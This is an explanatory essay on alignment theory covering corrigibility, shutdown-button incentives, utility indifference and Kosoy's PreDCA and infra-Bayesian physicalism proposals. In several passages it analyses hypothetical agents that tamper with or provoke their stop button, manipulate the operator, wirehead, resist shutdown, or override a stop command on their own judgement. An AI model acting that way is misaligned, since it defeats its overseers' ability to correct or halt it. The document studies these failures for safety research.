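# Identifying the human overseer as a computation in the AI's world-model: PreDCA and related proposals

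## The overseer as an input channel, and the alternative

AI alignment is the field that studies how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. One basic question is how a system should relate to its *overseer*, the human it should serve and who should be able to correct or stop it. Most formal models reduce that person to a signal, such as a reward score or a stop button. In a small family of proposals, the AI instead models the whole physical world, works out which programs that world is running, identifies one of them as its overseer, and acts on that person's behalf. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has developed the idea furthest, first as PreDCA in 2022 and then in a successor, superimitation. Nobody has built such a system, and the proposals consist of definitions, theorems and conjectures.

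### The Cartesian picture

Suppose an AI runs the machinery on a building site. The overseer is an operator who sits at a terminal in the site office. She reads progress reports, types in a score for each day's work, and has a button that should stop everything.

The usual way to model this AI is as a *Cartesian agent*, which stands outside its environment and interacts with it only by sending actions and receiving observations across a fixed boundary. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a podcast interview from April 2022, Kosoy explained to Filan that this model cannot represent the fact that the agent came into existence at some point, that something existed before it, or that someone might destroy or alter it.

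Such an agent receives the operator's input as a column of scores and a single bit for the button. A capable agent could still learn about the operator herself, for example that she scores harshly on Fridays and that loud noises make her reach for the button. But if its goal refers only to the scores or the bit, what it learns about her is useful to it only for influencing the scores or the bit.

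Two failures follow fairly directly. An agent whose goal is a high total score can do better by taking control of the keypad than by constructing a building, which researchers call wireheading. Since a halt would stop the scores, the agent also has a reason to cut the cable to the red button or talk the operator out of using it. The designers might respond by changing the goal to give the agent credit for halting after a press. But that goal depends on the state of the button, so a press by a falling hammer counts the same as a press by the operator, and the agent has a reason to drop the hammer itself if the credit for halting is large enough.

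### A button modelled as an observation

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) formalises this. It defines a *corrigible* agent as one that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report the breakage, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new systems or rewrites itself. Ordinary goal-directed agents have incentives against nearly all of this. An agent that maximises some utility function $U$ will usually achieve more $U$ if it goes on maximising $U$, even if it fully understands that its programmers meant to give it a different function.

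In their toy version, the agent first takes an action $a_1$. The programmers then press the button or don't, and the agent receives one observation $o$ from a finite set $O$. If $o$ is in a subset $Press \subset O$, the button has been pressed. Finally, the agent takes an action $a_2$. The programmers have a utility function $U_N$ for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another, $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function that meets five demands: the agent shuts down after a press, has no incentive to prevent a press, has no incentive to cause one, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise maximises $U_N$.

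The obvious combination uses $U_N$ when there is no press and $U_S$ when there is one, with some payoff $c$ for shutting down and a lower payoff for doing anything else after a press. An agent with this function does shut down once it observes a press. The problem arises earlier, when it can still affect whether a press happens. As an illustration with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose the operator will press with probability 0.5, and the site work is worth 10 if she doesn't. Leaving the button alone then has an expected value of $5 + 0.5c$. The agent could tamper with the cable, which would reduce the value of the site work to 9 and the chance of a press to 0.1. This gives $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1c$, or $8.1 + 0.1c$, which is better than leaving the button alone whenever $c$ is below 7.75. The agent could instead stage something alarming, which would also reduce the value of the work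 to 9 but raise the chance of a press to 0.9. This gives $0.9 + 0.9c$, which is better than leaving the button alone whenever $c$ is above 10.25.

So there is a safe window, but it depends on the agent losing utility when it tampers. If that loss falls from 1 to 0.1, the window shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, and as the loss goes to zero only the value 10 is left, which is the utility the agent expects from carrying on. Soares and colleagues prove two theorems that cover the general case. If the shutdown payoff is low enough, the agent gives up utility to prevent a press, and if it is high enough, the agent gives up utility to cause one. They regard the second possibility as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm so that people will press it.

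The natural repair is to make the agent indifferent. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets out the aim: an AI that wants to keep the switch working, does not want to prevent its use, and does not want to cause it. Following an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, Soares and colleagues add a correction to the shutdown payoff,

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1],$$

which pays the agent, in the event of a press, whatever it would have expected to get without one, and subtracts whatever it expects from shutting down. The two branches now have equal expected value after any first action. No incentive remains to pay for a change in the probability of a press as such. But the same algebra means that the agent ranks its first actions by $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$ alone. It plans exactly as a $U_N$-maximiser would if it were certain that no press would ever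 come.

This causes problems when, for example, an agent on a building site has to write control software for the cranes. It could write software that halts when the operator presses the button, but it won't make normal work even slightly worse to do so, because it plans as if the button will never be pressed. When the operator does press it, the main program stops but the cranes keep running.

A stranger result involves a coin toss in which heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails nothing. If the agent only watches, its expected value is 5. But it could build a tiny arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. In every future with no press, the coin then lands heads, so building the arm has an expected value of 10, and the agent builds it. Soares and colleagues thought that replacing conditional probability with counterfactual reasoning might fix this problem. The crane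 problem seemed harder to them because the compensation that causes it is central to the technique. Armstrong's version avoids the crane problem, but its agent acts as if it had false beliefs and so takes bad gambles.

On their account, adding penalties for deception and for blocking the button doesn't help much either. If an agent still gains from misleading its programmers and is penalized only for what matches a written definition of deception, it has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the definition doesn't cover. They compare adding these penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

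In the model, $Press$ is a set of observations, and a press by the arm is the same observation as a press by the operator. Changing the trigger from "the button is down" to "the operator has decided to stop the work" probably wouldn't solve the problem. Soares and colleagues don't discuss this change, but their theorems seem to apply to it, because they hold for any event whose probability the agent can influence, including a person's decision. An agent with the wrong payoff would manipulate the operator's mind instead of the cable. Including the operator helps only if she also changes what the agent is trying to achieve.

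(One can also accept a goal about the button and make use of it. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends building an AI that aims at its own shutdown. With access to its off-button it would push the button and be done, so an escape from human control would end in a halt and not in harm. Goldstein takes up the worry that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, and argues that the problem is not so serious. The scheme is a tripwire. Serving the person who holds the button is a separate matter.)

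### Finding the person in the world

Kosoy arrived at the alternative through a problem about knowledge. A Cartesian agent has to state its theories as predictions of its own inputs. The laws of physics describe fields and particles, not what a particular camera will record, so the agent also needs *bridge rules* that translate fields and particles into its own observations. This translation is extremely complicated.

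In the Filan interview, she gives the example of a towel thrown over the AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. The AI considers a theory on which ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, at which point one of the constants of nature changes. A physicist would reject this theory because covering one camera couldn't affect the fundamental laws. The Cartesian agent would take it seriously, because "all pixels black" is a very simple event in terms of its inputs and adds almost nothing to the theory's length.

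The operator is in a similar position to the towel, though Kosoy does not make that comparison there. In terms of the agent's inputs, "the button reads pressed" takes one bit to express, while "the woman in the site office wants the work to stop" would take an enormous description. A designer who has to write goals in terms of inputs will therefore end up writing them about the button rather than about what the operator wants.

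A *naturalized agent* models itself as one part of the physical world, with no privileged place in it. Its theories describe the world from a bird's-eye view, and it then searches that world for places where its own source code is running. The inputs which that code receives there are what the agent should expect to see if the theory is right, and it tests the theory against them. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, supply the mathematics, including an operation called the bridge transform that derives from a hypothesis which programs the physical universe executes. ("Infra-Bayesian" refers to their treatment of Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that does not reduce to a single probability: the agent keeps a whole set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst-case expectation.)

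If a human mind is also a computation that the physical world carries out, the AI on the building site can find the operator in its model in much the same way it finds itself, and then try to infer what she is trying to achieve. Her scores are then no longer the goal but evidence about her, together with everything else she does. Forging them gains the AI nothing, since a forged score doesn't change what she wants. The AI still learns about her through its sensors and can be wrong about her, but its goal now refers to her rather than to its sensor inputs.

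PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, does this in three steps. Under each hypothesis about the world, the AI first looks for its *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. It then classifies them to identify the human it should serve, and discards hypotheses in which a precursor is hostile. Finally, it infers a utility function from that human's behaviour and acts to satisfy that function.

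Both the framework and the protocol have been renamed. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the framework, appeared in late 2021, and PreDCA, the protocol, in 2022. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation, or PSI, and called it a "hypothesized" protocol for learning and acting on the user's values. More recently she has renamed the framework formal computational realism and the protocol computational superimitation, or COSI. These names seem to be recent, since *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a post from April 2025, still used the old name for the framework. Her claims for the protocol are modest. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her research group, calls it only "one candidate approach".

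### Identification, assistance and deference

Suppose the AI does find the operator. The claim that it recognises her authority could then mean any of three quite different things.

*Identification* is correctly picking out the operator, rather than her employer, the engineer who wrote the AI's code, or a thief at the terminal. *Assistance* is acting for the operator's goals. *Deference* is obeying her actual command to stop, whether or not the AI expects stopping to serve her goals.

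Any of these can occur without the others. A button wired straight into the power supply gives deference without identification, since it works for anyone who presses it, including the thief. A trustee may know who the beneficiary is, work faithfully for her, and still be entitled to refuse her instructions. An AI could identify the operator correctly and form a good estimate of what she wants from the finished building. It could then see her reach for the red button because of a false alarm and conclude that she would be better off if the work continued.

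PreDCA's three steps cover identification and assistance but not deference, and Kosoy's wider views suggest that the omission is deliberate. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, she contrasts her position with plans for a restricted AI that does one narrow job. She thinks it is easier to align a "sovereign", a full superintelligence that acts on its own judgement, using PSI or something like it. If the AI has the right goals, a command to stop should rarely be necessary, and a mistaken one could do damage. But people usually want a stop button because they fear that the AI's goals are wrong.

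Soares and colleagues warned about this kind of scheme years before PreDCA existed. A popular suggestion is that an AI that is unsure of its goals, and learns them from people, will automatically accept correction. (The off-switch game, a small formal model of an AI deciding whether to let a human turn it off, examines when that holds.) Soares and colleagues imagine an AI instructed to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. Its programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can tell it how dissatisfied they are. The AI does learn from people, by investigating whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more, but it resists every attempt to turn it off because that would interrupt the drugging.

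PreDCA does not maximise satisfaction, so the drugs example is not a direct objection to it, but the general point is harder to answer. The programmers in the example could correct the AI's beliefs about what satisfies people, but not the rule by which it turned facts about people into a goal. PreDCA is also such a rule, though a far more careful one. If the operator came to believe that the rule had produced the wrong goal and pressed the red button, the AI would treat her press as one more piece of evidence to interpret by the same rule.

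## How the world-model says which programs are running

The AI on the building site has to find the operator before it can interpret anything she does. In infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), finding her means establishing that the physical world is running the program of her mind, so the framework needs an exact definition of when a world counts as running a program.

### Physical states, program outputs and a belief about both

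A hypothesis in IBP is a belief $\Theta$ about two sets at once, $\Phi$ and $\Gamma$.

Each member of $\Phi$ is a possible physical state of the universe across all of space and time. Each hypothesis has its own $\Phi$. Kosoy explained to Filan that one hypothesis might describe the world in terms of tennis balls and people, and another in terms of atoms or quantum fields.

The set $\Gamma$ is the same for every hypothesis. Each of its members assigns an output to every program the AI might care about, so with three programs that each print 0 or 1, $\Gamma$ has eight members. The programs can be small or large. Examples in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* include computing 7×9 and computing how a complete description of someone's neurons would respond to a given sensory input. For the building site, one relevant output would be how the program for the operator's brain responds when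 she sees a crane swing out over the road.

If all the programs halt, exactly one member of $\Gamma$ is correct. The others contain mistakes, such as 7×9 = 16. The AI needs these false assignments because it cannot compute everything, so it must be able to be unsure about a program's output, as it is about tomorrow's weather. It also needs them to test whether a program is running, because the test compares the world in which the program outputs one thing with the world in which it outputs another, and at least one of those outputs is false. Programs that never halt are also assigned an imaginary output, which is harmless because no observation could ever contradict it.

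The belief $\Theta$ links the two sets. It might include the belief that the number on a calculator's screen is the output of the calculator's program. The AI starts from a prior that favours simple hypotheses but allows any connection between physics and programs, or none, and it uses evidence to narrow these down. Nobody therefore has to specify in advance which physical arrangements count as which programs.

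Like any infra-Bayesian belief, $\Theta$ is a set of probability distributions. More exactly, its members are "contributions", which are like distributions except that the total may be less than one. The set must be closed and convex, and if it contains a contribution, it must also contain all smaller ones. Using a set allows $\Theta$ to express Knightian uncertainty, which Kosoy regards as indispensable. If the AI is certain that 2+2 is 4, the universe trivially counts as running 2+2. She says that with ordinary probabilities, nearly every program counts as running. An example after the definition shows why.

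### The test for running a program

In the interview with Filan, Kosoy explains informally that the universe runs a program if the physical world would be different had the program's output been different. For example, the operator's program, given the swinging crane as its input, might output either "press" or "leave it". If the hypothesis implies that the crane would stop in one case and carry on in the other, then the world it describes is running her program on that input. If it implies that the building site would be the same in both cases, the AI has no grounds for believing that the program is being run on that input.

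The AI locates itself in the same way. In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent supposes first that its source code, given "red room" as input, outputs "raise the left hand", and then that it outputs "raise the right hand". If the physical world differs between the two cases, the hypothesis predicts a red room, because under that hypothesis the world is running the agent with that input.

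The framework records the results of such tests as subsets of $\Gamma$. A subset $\alpha$ contains the assignments that a given physical history leaves open. If every assignment in $\alpha$ gives the same output for a program, the program is running, or *instantiated* in the framework's terminology. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* illustrates this with 7×9. If one assignment in $\alpha$ has 7×9 = 16 and another has 7×9 = 42, then nothing in that universe can depend on the product. So nobody there has ever typed it into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

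The bridge transform takes a belief about programs and physics and returns a belief that also covers $\alpha$. If $\square^c X$ stands for the beliefs one can hold about a set $X$, and $2^\Gamma$ for the set of all subsets of $\Gamma$, its type is

$$\mathrm{Br}: \square^c(\Gamma \times \Phi) \to \square^c(\Gamma \times 2^\Gamma \times \Phi).$$

A contribution $\omega$ belongs to $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if it meets two conditions. First, it may give weight only to triples $(\gamma, \alpha, \varphi)$ in which $\gamma$ is a member of $\alpha$, since the correct assignment has to be among those that physics leaves open. The second condition must hold for every function $s: \Gamma \to \Gamma$. If we replace each $\gamma$ with $s(\gamma)$ while keeping $\alpha$ and $\varphi$ fixed, delete any weight on assignments outside their $\alpha$, and then drop $\alpha$ from the triple, the result must be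 a contribution in $\Theta$. This means that if the AI claims that physics leaves certain assignments open, it must be prepared to believe in any of them, given the same physical history.

### Two programs and a lamp

The world in this illustration, which is not one of Kosoy's own examples, is small enough to work through by hand. It contains one lamp and two programs, P and Q, which each output 0 or 1. A machine runs P, and nothing runs Q. An electrician has connected the lamp to the machine, so the lamp is on if P outputs 1 and off if P outputs 0.

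$\Phi$ has two members, on and off. $\Gamma$ has four, written 00, 01, 10 and 11, with P's output first. The AI knows the wiring but has complete Knightian uncertainty about the outputs. $\Theta$ therefore contains every contribution that gives weight only to the pairs (00, off), (01, off), (10, on) and (11, on).

Suppose the lamp is on. The subset $\alpha = \{10, 11\}$ passes. A reshuffling can move weight between 10 and 11, or to 00 or 01, where it falls outside $\alpha$ and disappears. Any remaining weight is on (10, on) or (11, on), both of which $\Theta$ allows. The subset $\alpha = \{00, 10\}$ fails because a reshuffling can move weight to 00, which is inside $\alpha$. The result is (00, on), a lit lamp with P outputting 0, which $\Theta$ excludes.

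| Subset $\alpha$, lamp on | P | Q | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{10, 11\}$ | running | not running | yes |
| $\{10\}$ | running | running | yes |
| $\{11\}$ | running | running | yes |
| $\{00, 10\}$ | not running | running | no |
| all four | not running | not running | no |

P is running in every row that passes, as it should be. The AI can't determine whether Q is running, because the transform allows both possibilities. The possibility that Q is running causes considerable problems later.

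With ordinary probabilities in place of the Knightian uncertainty, each of the four permitted pairs gets a quarter. To claim that P is running and Q is not when the lamp is on, the AI would have to put a quarter on 10 and a quarter on 11, both with $\alpha = \{10, 11\}$. The claim fails because one of the reshufflings sends everything to 11, which puts a half on (11, on), where the belief allows only a quarter. Putting only part of the weight on $\{10, 11\}$ fails for the same reason. The AI can place its whole probability only on subsets with a single member, and in those both programs are running. Under this definition, assigning definite probabilities to Q's output has the same effect as finding a physical trace of it.

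The test also handles partial dependence. Suppose the lamp is faulty and comes on with probability 0.9 if P outputs 1 and 0.2 if P outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", or 0.3 in total. Kosoy and Appel prove that for a single program with two outputs, this overlap is the highest probability the AI can give to the program not running, so P is running with probability at least 0.7.

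Kosoy and Appel say that most of the justification for their definition of the bridge transform comes from its mathematical properties. For instance, if the physical states are replaced with the facts about programs that the transform extracted from them, applying the transform again extracts the same facts. Such properties are some evidence that the definition is natural, but other definitions might share them. One open problem listed in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* is to find a set of properties that only one bridge transform satisfies.

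### The number of copies

If the electrician adds a second lamp and a second machine running P, the result for the programs does not change, because the test checks whether P is running and doesn't count how many instances there are.

Kosoy thinks this is correct, and told Filan that the number of copies is "not even a well-defined thing". Two servers running the same AI in different rooms look like two copies, and presumably still do if someone moves them into the same room. It is less clear how many copies are running on a single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, or on a computer with thicker wires. There seems to be no principled place to draw the line. The input does make a difference, though. If a world runs an agent both with a red room and with a green room as its input, those are two separate facts about that world.

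For a physicalist AI, ten exact duplicates of the operator having the same experiences would be no different from one. Martín Soto, who published a critique of PreDCA in November 2022, granted that Kosoy has valid philosophical arguments for this. But he worried that the people the AI serves may well believe the number of duplicates matters, and that an AI built on the opposite assumption might misread their values. That concern seems fair, though it would rarely come up in ordinary work.

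### Programs that nobody is running

Soto had a more basic objection in the same critique. Suppose a machine is running a program that searches for a model of a formal theory, meaning a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. A second program, which no machine is running, searches for a contradiction that follows from the axioms. A theory with a model contains no contradiction, so the searches can't both succeed, and an AI that knows basic mathematics will know this. If the contradiction search had come out differently, the model search would have too, and the physical world would have looked different. The contradiction search therefore passes the test even though it isn't running.

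The same thing happens in the lamp world. Let P be the model search and Q the contradiction search, both with a deadline, and suppose the AI knows that exactly one will succeed in time. It then rules out 00 and 11. When the lamp is on, only 10 is left, so $\alpha$ must be $\{10\}$ and Q counts as running.

Soto concluded that the bridge transform finds the programs whose outputs the world contains information about, and that the world doesn't always run those programs. He noted that Kosoy had said much the same. He thought the problem was too deeply built into the framework to patch, and that a solution would probably change the framework substantially.

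Kosoy replied that if one program is an uploaded human, any functionally equivalent program is an uploaded human too. She did not try to turn the test into one for execution. Soto then gave a harder example. Let Q simulate a room containing a person and a computer. The computer searches for a contradiction and gives the person an electric shock if it finds one, and Q outputs one bit recording whether the person screamed. P is still the plain model search. Given the deadline, P's output is always the opposite of Q's. Soto asked whether running P then means that there is a person in a room who may get a shock.

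Her answer, which Soto accepted, was that a real person, or a real simulation of one, involves many other running computations, covering everything the person does throughout the process as well as the final scream. If the world runs only P, the outputs of those other computations remain undetermined, and the bridge transform won't count them as running. One can't rearrange P into a program that produces those outputs, because P doesn't contain the information.

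The reply does settle the most important point for finding the operator, which is that neither a single bit that happens to correlate with her behaviour nor a rough prediction of it counts as her. Knowing that she dislikes loud noises, for example, leaves nearly all of her exact responses undetermined. But Soto's description of the test still stands. It implies, though neither of them says so, that a complete and accurate record of how the operator would respond to some set of situations would count as the operator in those situations, however it was produced. This may not matter in practice, because it is hard to see how anything could produce such a record without carrying out her computation or an equivalent one. An AI that uses this test is still looking for a pattern of information, which could exist in places other than her body at the terminal.

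### The monotonicity principle

The AI's preferences in IBP also concern programs. Its loss function, the quantity it tries to minimise, depends on which programs are running and what they output, not on physical states. This is because $\Phi$ changes from one hypothesis to the next, so a goal about quarks or paperclips would need its own bridge rules to translate it between hypotheses. A physicalist paperclip maximiser instead picks a model of physics that defines "paperclip" and wants the universe to run computations of that model with many paperclips in them, so it has no reason to prefer a real paperclip to a simulated one.

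In the original version of the framework, such preferences must obey the *monotonicity principle*, which means that running more programs can never increase the loss. The agent may want a program to run or be indifferent to it, but it can't want the program not to run. Kosoy told Filan that this was the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework.

The principle follows from the rows of the lamp table in which Q is running. The AI can be sure that P is running but never that Q isn't. Kosoy explains that any description of the world might be a coarse version of a finer one. There could be a further level of detail beneath the quantum fields that encodes many suffering humans, and the AI can't rule this out. Suppose Q is the program of a person in pain, and the AI assigns a loss of 5 if Q is running and 0 if it isn't. The AI judges each action by its worst case, in which Q is running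 whatever the AI does. Every action therefore has a loss of 5, and the preference never affects a decision.

One strange consequence is that the destruction of the whole universe is always the worst possible outcome. Another is that adding a world with no causal connection to this one can never make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, the worst outcome is its own death, which suggests that it would resist being shut down.

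About a year after the framework appeared, Kosoy wrote that the strongest objection to it was the apparent conflict between this principle and human preferences. People can easily imagine worlds worse than nothing. The conflict would matter less if IBP described only the AI, but PreDCA has the AI infer the operator's utility function and then act on it. If the operator wants some computation full of suffering not to exist, a monotonic loss function cannot express that preference. A reader asked how the framework could model humans at all, given that they can imagine outcomes worse than death, and Kosoy's short answer was that she didn't know.

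She and Appel had listed several possible responses. Perhaps humans aren't perfect physicalists, since they evolved with no need to be. People who seem to prefer death to the worst outcomes may give some probability to an afterlife. Or perhaps one should accept the odd conclusions. Kosoy later sketched a variant based on the first suggestion, in which the AI models itself as an ordinary part of the world but treats the user as a Cartesian agent. The AI's loss function can then depend on the user's own actions and observations, with no monotonicity constraint. The drawback is that this variant needs bridge rules again, this time for the user.

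### How Kosoy removed it

Kosoy's more direct solution was the *conservative bridge transform*, which starts with everything the original transform admits and keeps only the contributions with the largest subsets $\alpha$, which are those with the fewest programs running. Some further steps make the result a valid belief again. In the lamp world, it keeps $\{10, 11\}$ and discards $\{10\}$ and $\{11\}$, so P is running and Q definitely isn't. Kosoy interprets this as meaning that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. The AI can now act on a loss function that penalizes a program's running.

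Marcus Ogren presented the new version, with proofs, in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which credits Kosoy with all of the mathematics. It shows that the conservative transform, unlike the original one, can produce any hypothesis that meets the framework's revised coherence conditions, including hypotheses in which particular programs are not running.

The change has a drawback that Kosoy and Appel anticipated. In their first account of the framework, they mention a very similar move as a "cheap way to escape monotonicity", but set it aside because it is incompatible with refinement, the process of replacing a vague belief with a more precise one. They expected this incompatibility to damage the agent's ability to learn. The new version has the same problem, and Ogren gives a small counterexample in a footnote that also applies to the lamp. Suppose the AI knows nothing about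 the wiring, so that $\Theta$ allows all eight combinations of assignment and lamp. Under the original transform, anything might be running. Under the conservative one, all four assignments stay open whether the lamp is on or off, and the AI concludes that neither program is running. If it then learns that the lamp follows P, it has to conclude that P is running. Learning more should eliminate possibilities, but here it has added one that the vaguer belief had ruled out.

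This means a sufficiently ignorant hypothesis would imply with full confidence that the operator doesn't exist. That needn't be fatal, because the AI weighs many hypotheses, and evidence should favour those that connect her program to what happens in the site office. But nobody has proved that the AI would learn the right ones. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining hole in the framework. In particular, there are no regret bounds for physicalist agents, which would guarantee a limit on how much such an agent loses by not knowing at the start which hypothesis is true.

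Kosoy also thinks the monotonicity principle reflects a limit on learning that remains under the new transform. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't learn with confidence that one isn't. This matters less for recognising the operator once she is in view than for ruling out other candidates, such as an unseen agent whose computer is simulating the entire building site.

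## How a program is recognised as an agent with goals

The bridge transform gives the AI a collection of running programs but doesn't identify which of them have goals. On the building site, these programs would include the crane's control software, the payroll spreadsheet, a thermostat and the operator's mind. Kosoy proposes scoring each program by how well it pursues some goal compared with randomly chosen policies, and subtracting points if the goal takes a long description. The same calculation gives the AI an estimate of the program's goal.

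### The agency score

Let $G$ be a program and $U$ a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The program's *policy*, $G^*$, is the complete rule for what it does after every possible series of inputs. Kosoy's measure $g$ is

$$g(G \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[\,U(\lceil G \rceil, \pi) \geq U(\lceil G \rceil, G^*)\,\big].$$

Here $\lceil G \rceil$ is the program's boundary, the place in the world where its inputs arrive and its outputs leave. $U(\lceil G \rceil, \pi)$ is the world's value under $U$ if something with policy $\pi$ sat inside that boundary, and $\xi$ is the distribution from which random policies are drawn. The probability is the chance that a random policy would score at least as high on $U$ as $G$ does. If that chance is one in a thousand, $g$ is about 10, and each further point halves the chance.

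This isn't enough by itself, because everything is extremely good at something. A table is unbeatable at being exactly the table it is. The second ingredient is $K(U)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of the goal, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The probability that $G$ has the goal $U$ is then

$$\Pr[U] \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[\,U(\lceil G \rceil, \pi) \geq U(\lceil G \rceil, G^*)\,\big]}.$$

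Taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into $g(G \mid U) - K(U)$, the *agency score*. So the most probable goal is also the one that makes the program look most like an agent. PreDCA also uses the score to choose between programs. Infinitely many would produce the behaviour the AI sees from the operator, and the AI is supposed to pick the one with the highest score.

Suppose the operator makes 40 decisions about whether to stop the crane. One candidate goal is that no load should pass over people. Suppose this goal takes 10 bits to describe, though in reality it would take many more. In 30 of the 40 cases, somebody is near the crane and the goal determines what she should do. She gets all 30 right. In the other 10, either choice is equally good under the goal. If each random policy is a series of coin tosses, one in $2^{30}$ does as well as she does, so $g$ is 30. Subtracting the 10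 bits gives a score of 20.

The rival goal "make exactly these 40 choices" has a higher $g$, because only one random policy in $2^{40}$ satisfies it. But if the choices have no shorter description, listing them takes about 40 bits, so the goal's score is about 0. The formula therefore makes the first goal about $2^{20}$ (a million) times as probable as the second.

### A copy of the brain as a goal

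The coin tosses matter a great deal here. A reader of an early summary of PreDCA asked what $\xi$ was supposed to be, and pointed out that making it uniform has an awkward consequence. If the operator makes more choices than there are bits in a description of her brain, her goal seems to be "act exactly as this brain would".

Suppose that 100 bits are enough to describe her brain, and that the safety goal still takes 10 bits and determines three quarters of her choices. After $n$ choices, the safety goal scores $0.75n - 10$ and the brain-copy goal scores $n - 100$. The copy has a positive score after 100 choices and overtakes the safety goal after 360. Describing a real brain takes vastly more than 100 bits, but a policy also contains vastly more choices than anyone makes in a lifetime, because it covers every series of inputs she might have received. With two possible inputs per step, there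 are about $10^{15}$ different series of 50 inputs. So the objection seems correct for uniform sampling. The resulting goal would be useless, because the AI would learn from it only that the operator wants to behave like herself, and nothing about what she wants for the people under the crane.

Uniform sampling can also give a rock a higher score than it gives the operator. A rock that stays put 40 times in a row perfectly achieves the goal "stay put". If that goal takes 5 bits to describe, the rock scores 35, while the operator scores only 20.

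Both problems disappear if $\xi$ makes simple policies more likely, giving a policy whose shortest program is $K(\pi)$ bits long a probability of roughly $2^{-K(\pi)}$. The chance of drawing the operator's exact behaviour is then about $2^{-100}$ however many choices she makes, so the brain-copy goal has a $g$ of about 100 and a score of about 0. The rock's score also drops to about 0, since a random policy is quite likely to be as simple as the rock's. Kosoy and Appel had suggested a simplicity prior for $\xi$ when they first defined the physicalist version of $g$, before PreDCA. The reader's objection therefore counts against sampling uniformly, but not against the definition Kosoy had in mind.

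### Kosoy's later definition

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* builds simplicity in directly. Its Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM, assigns to a policy $\pi$ the score

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U, M} \Big( \min_{\pi' :\, E_{\zeta_M \pi'}[U] \,\geq\, E_{\zeta_M \pi}[U]} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U, M) \Big).$$

$M$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The prior $\zeta_M$, which favours worlds with short programs on that machine, represents the agent's beliefs. The first term is the length of the simplest policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$ by the goal $U$, given those beliefs. The second is the length of the shortest description of the goal and the beliefs together. The supremum selects the most favourable interpretation of $\pi$. A variant, $g'$, keeps the probability from the 2022 formula and draws the random policies from a simplicity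 prior. Kosoy slightly prefers the version above because she has established more of its properties, and she lists whether the two are the same measure as an open problem.

A policy can never score much more than its own description length. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore suggests reading the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. A rock scores low because its policy takes hardly any bits to describe. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that maximises expected utility under a simplicity prior, scores infinity because no computable policy can match it. A long description alone should not be enough for a high score, since a policy made of coin tosses has a very long one. Kosoy conjectures, but has not proved, that such policies score no more on average than the description length of the program that turns the tosses into actions.

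The same change also lowers the scores of genuine agents. Suppose a 6-bit procedure can work out what the crane safety goal requires. A 16-bit program containing the goal and the procedure now does as well as the operator, so her score falls from 20 to 6.

A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argued that this happens generally. Consider a program that approximates AIXI by brute force, with a parameter that controls how thorough the search is. This parameter can be enormous and still have a short description, for instance as a value of the fast-growing Ackermann function. The program is then short, yet with unlimited time it outperforms practically anything. So even a policy that optimises very strongly might have a low score, because a short program can match it. Kosoy replied that she knew this and expects the unbounded measure to be only a toy model. A realistic measure would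 also penalise computing time.

That seems like the right repair. A crane operator can decide in a second whether to stop the crane, which brute force could not do within the age of the universe, and the skill that lets her do so would presumably take many bits to describe. But the repair means that the definition that rules out the brain-copy goal is a placeholder for one Kosoy still has to work out.

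### Goals and mistakes

The operator will also make mistakes, and the AI has to distinguish these from what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to make this distinction.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits a person into a *reward function* $R$, which is what she wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with her policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The paper assumes that the AI already knows her whole policy, which matches PreDCA's situation quite well, because an AI that has found the operator's program has all the information about her behaviour. Even so, every reward function is compatible with some planner. Whatever the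 AI does, there is a reward function it can't rule out under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible.

The usual remedy is to favour the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any:

- a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything
- a greedy planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does
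- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of $-1$ for doing what $\pi$ does

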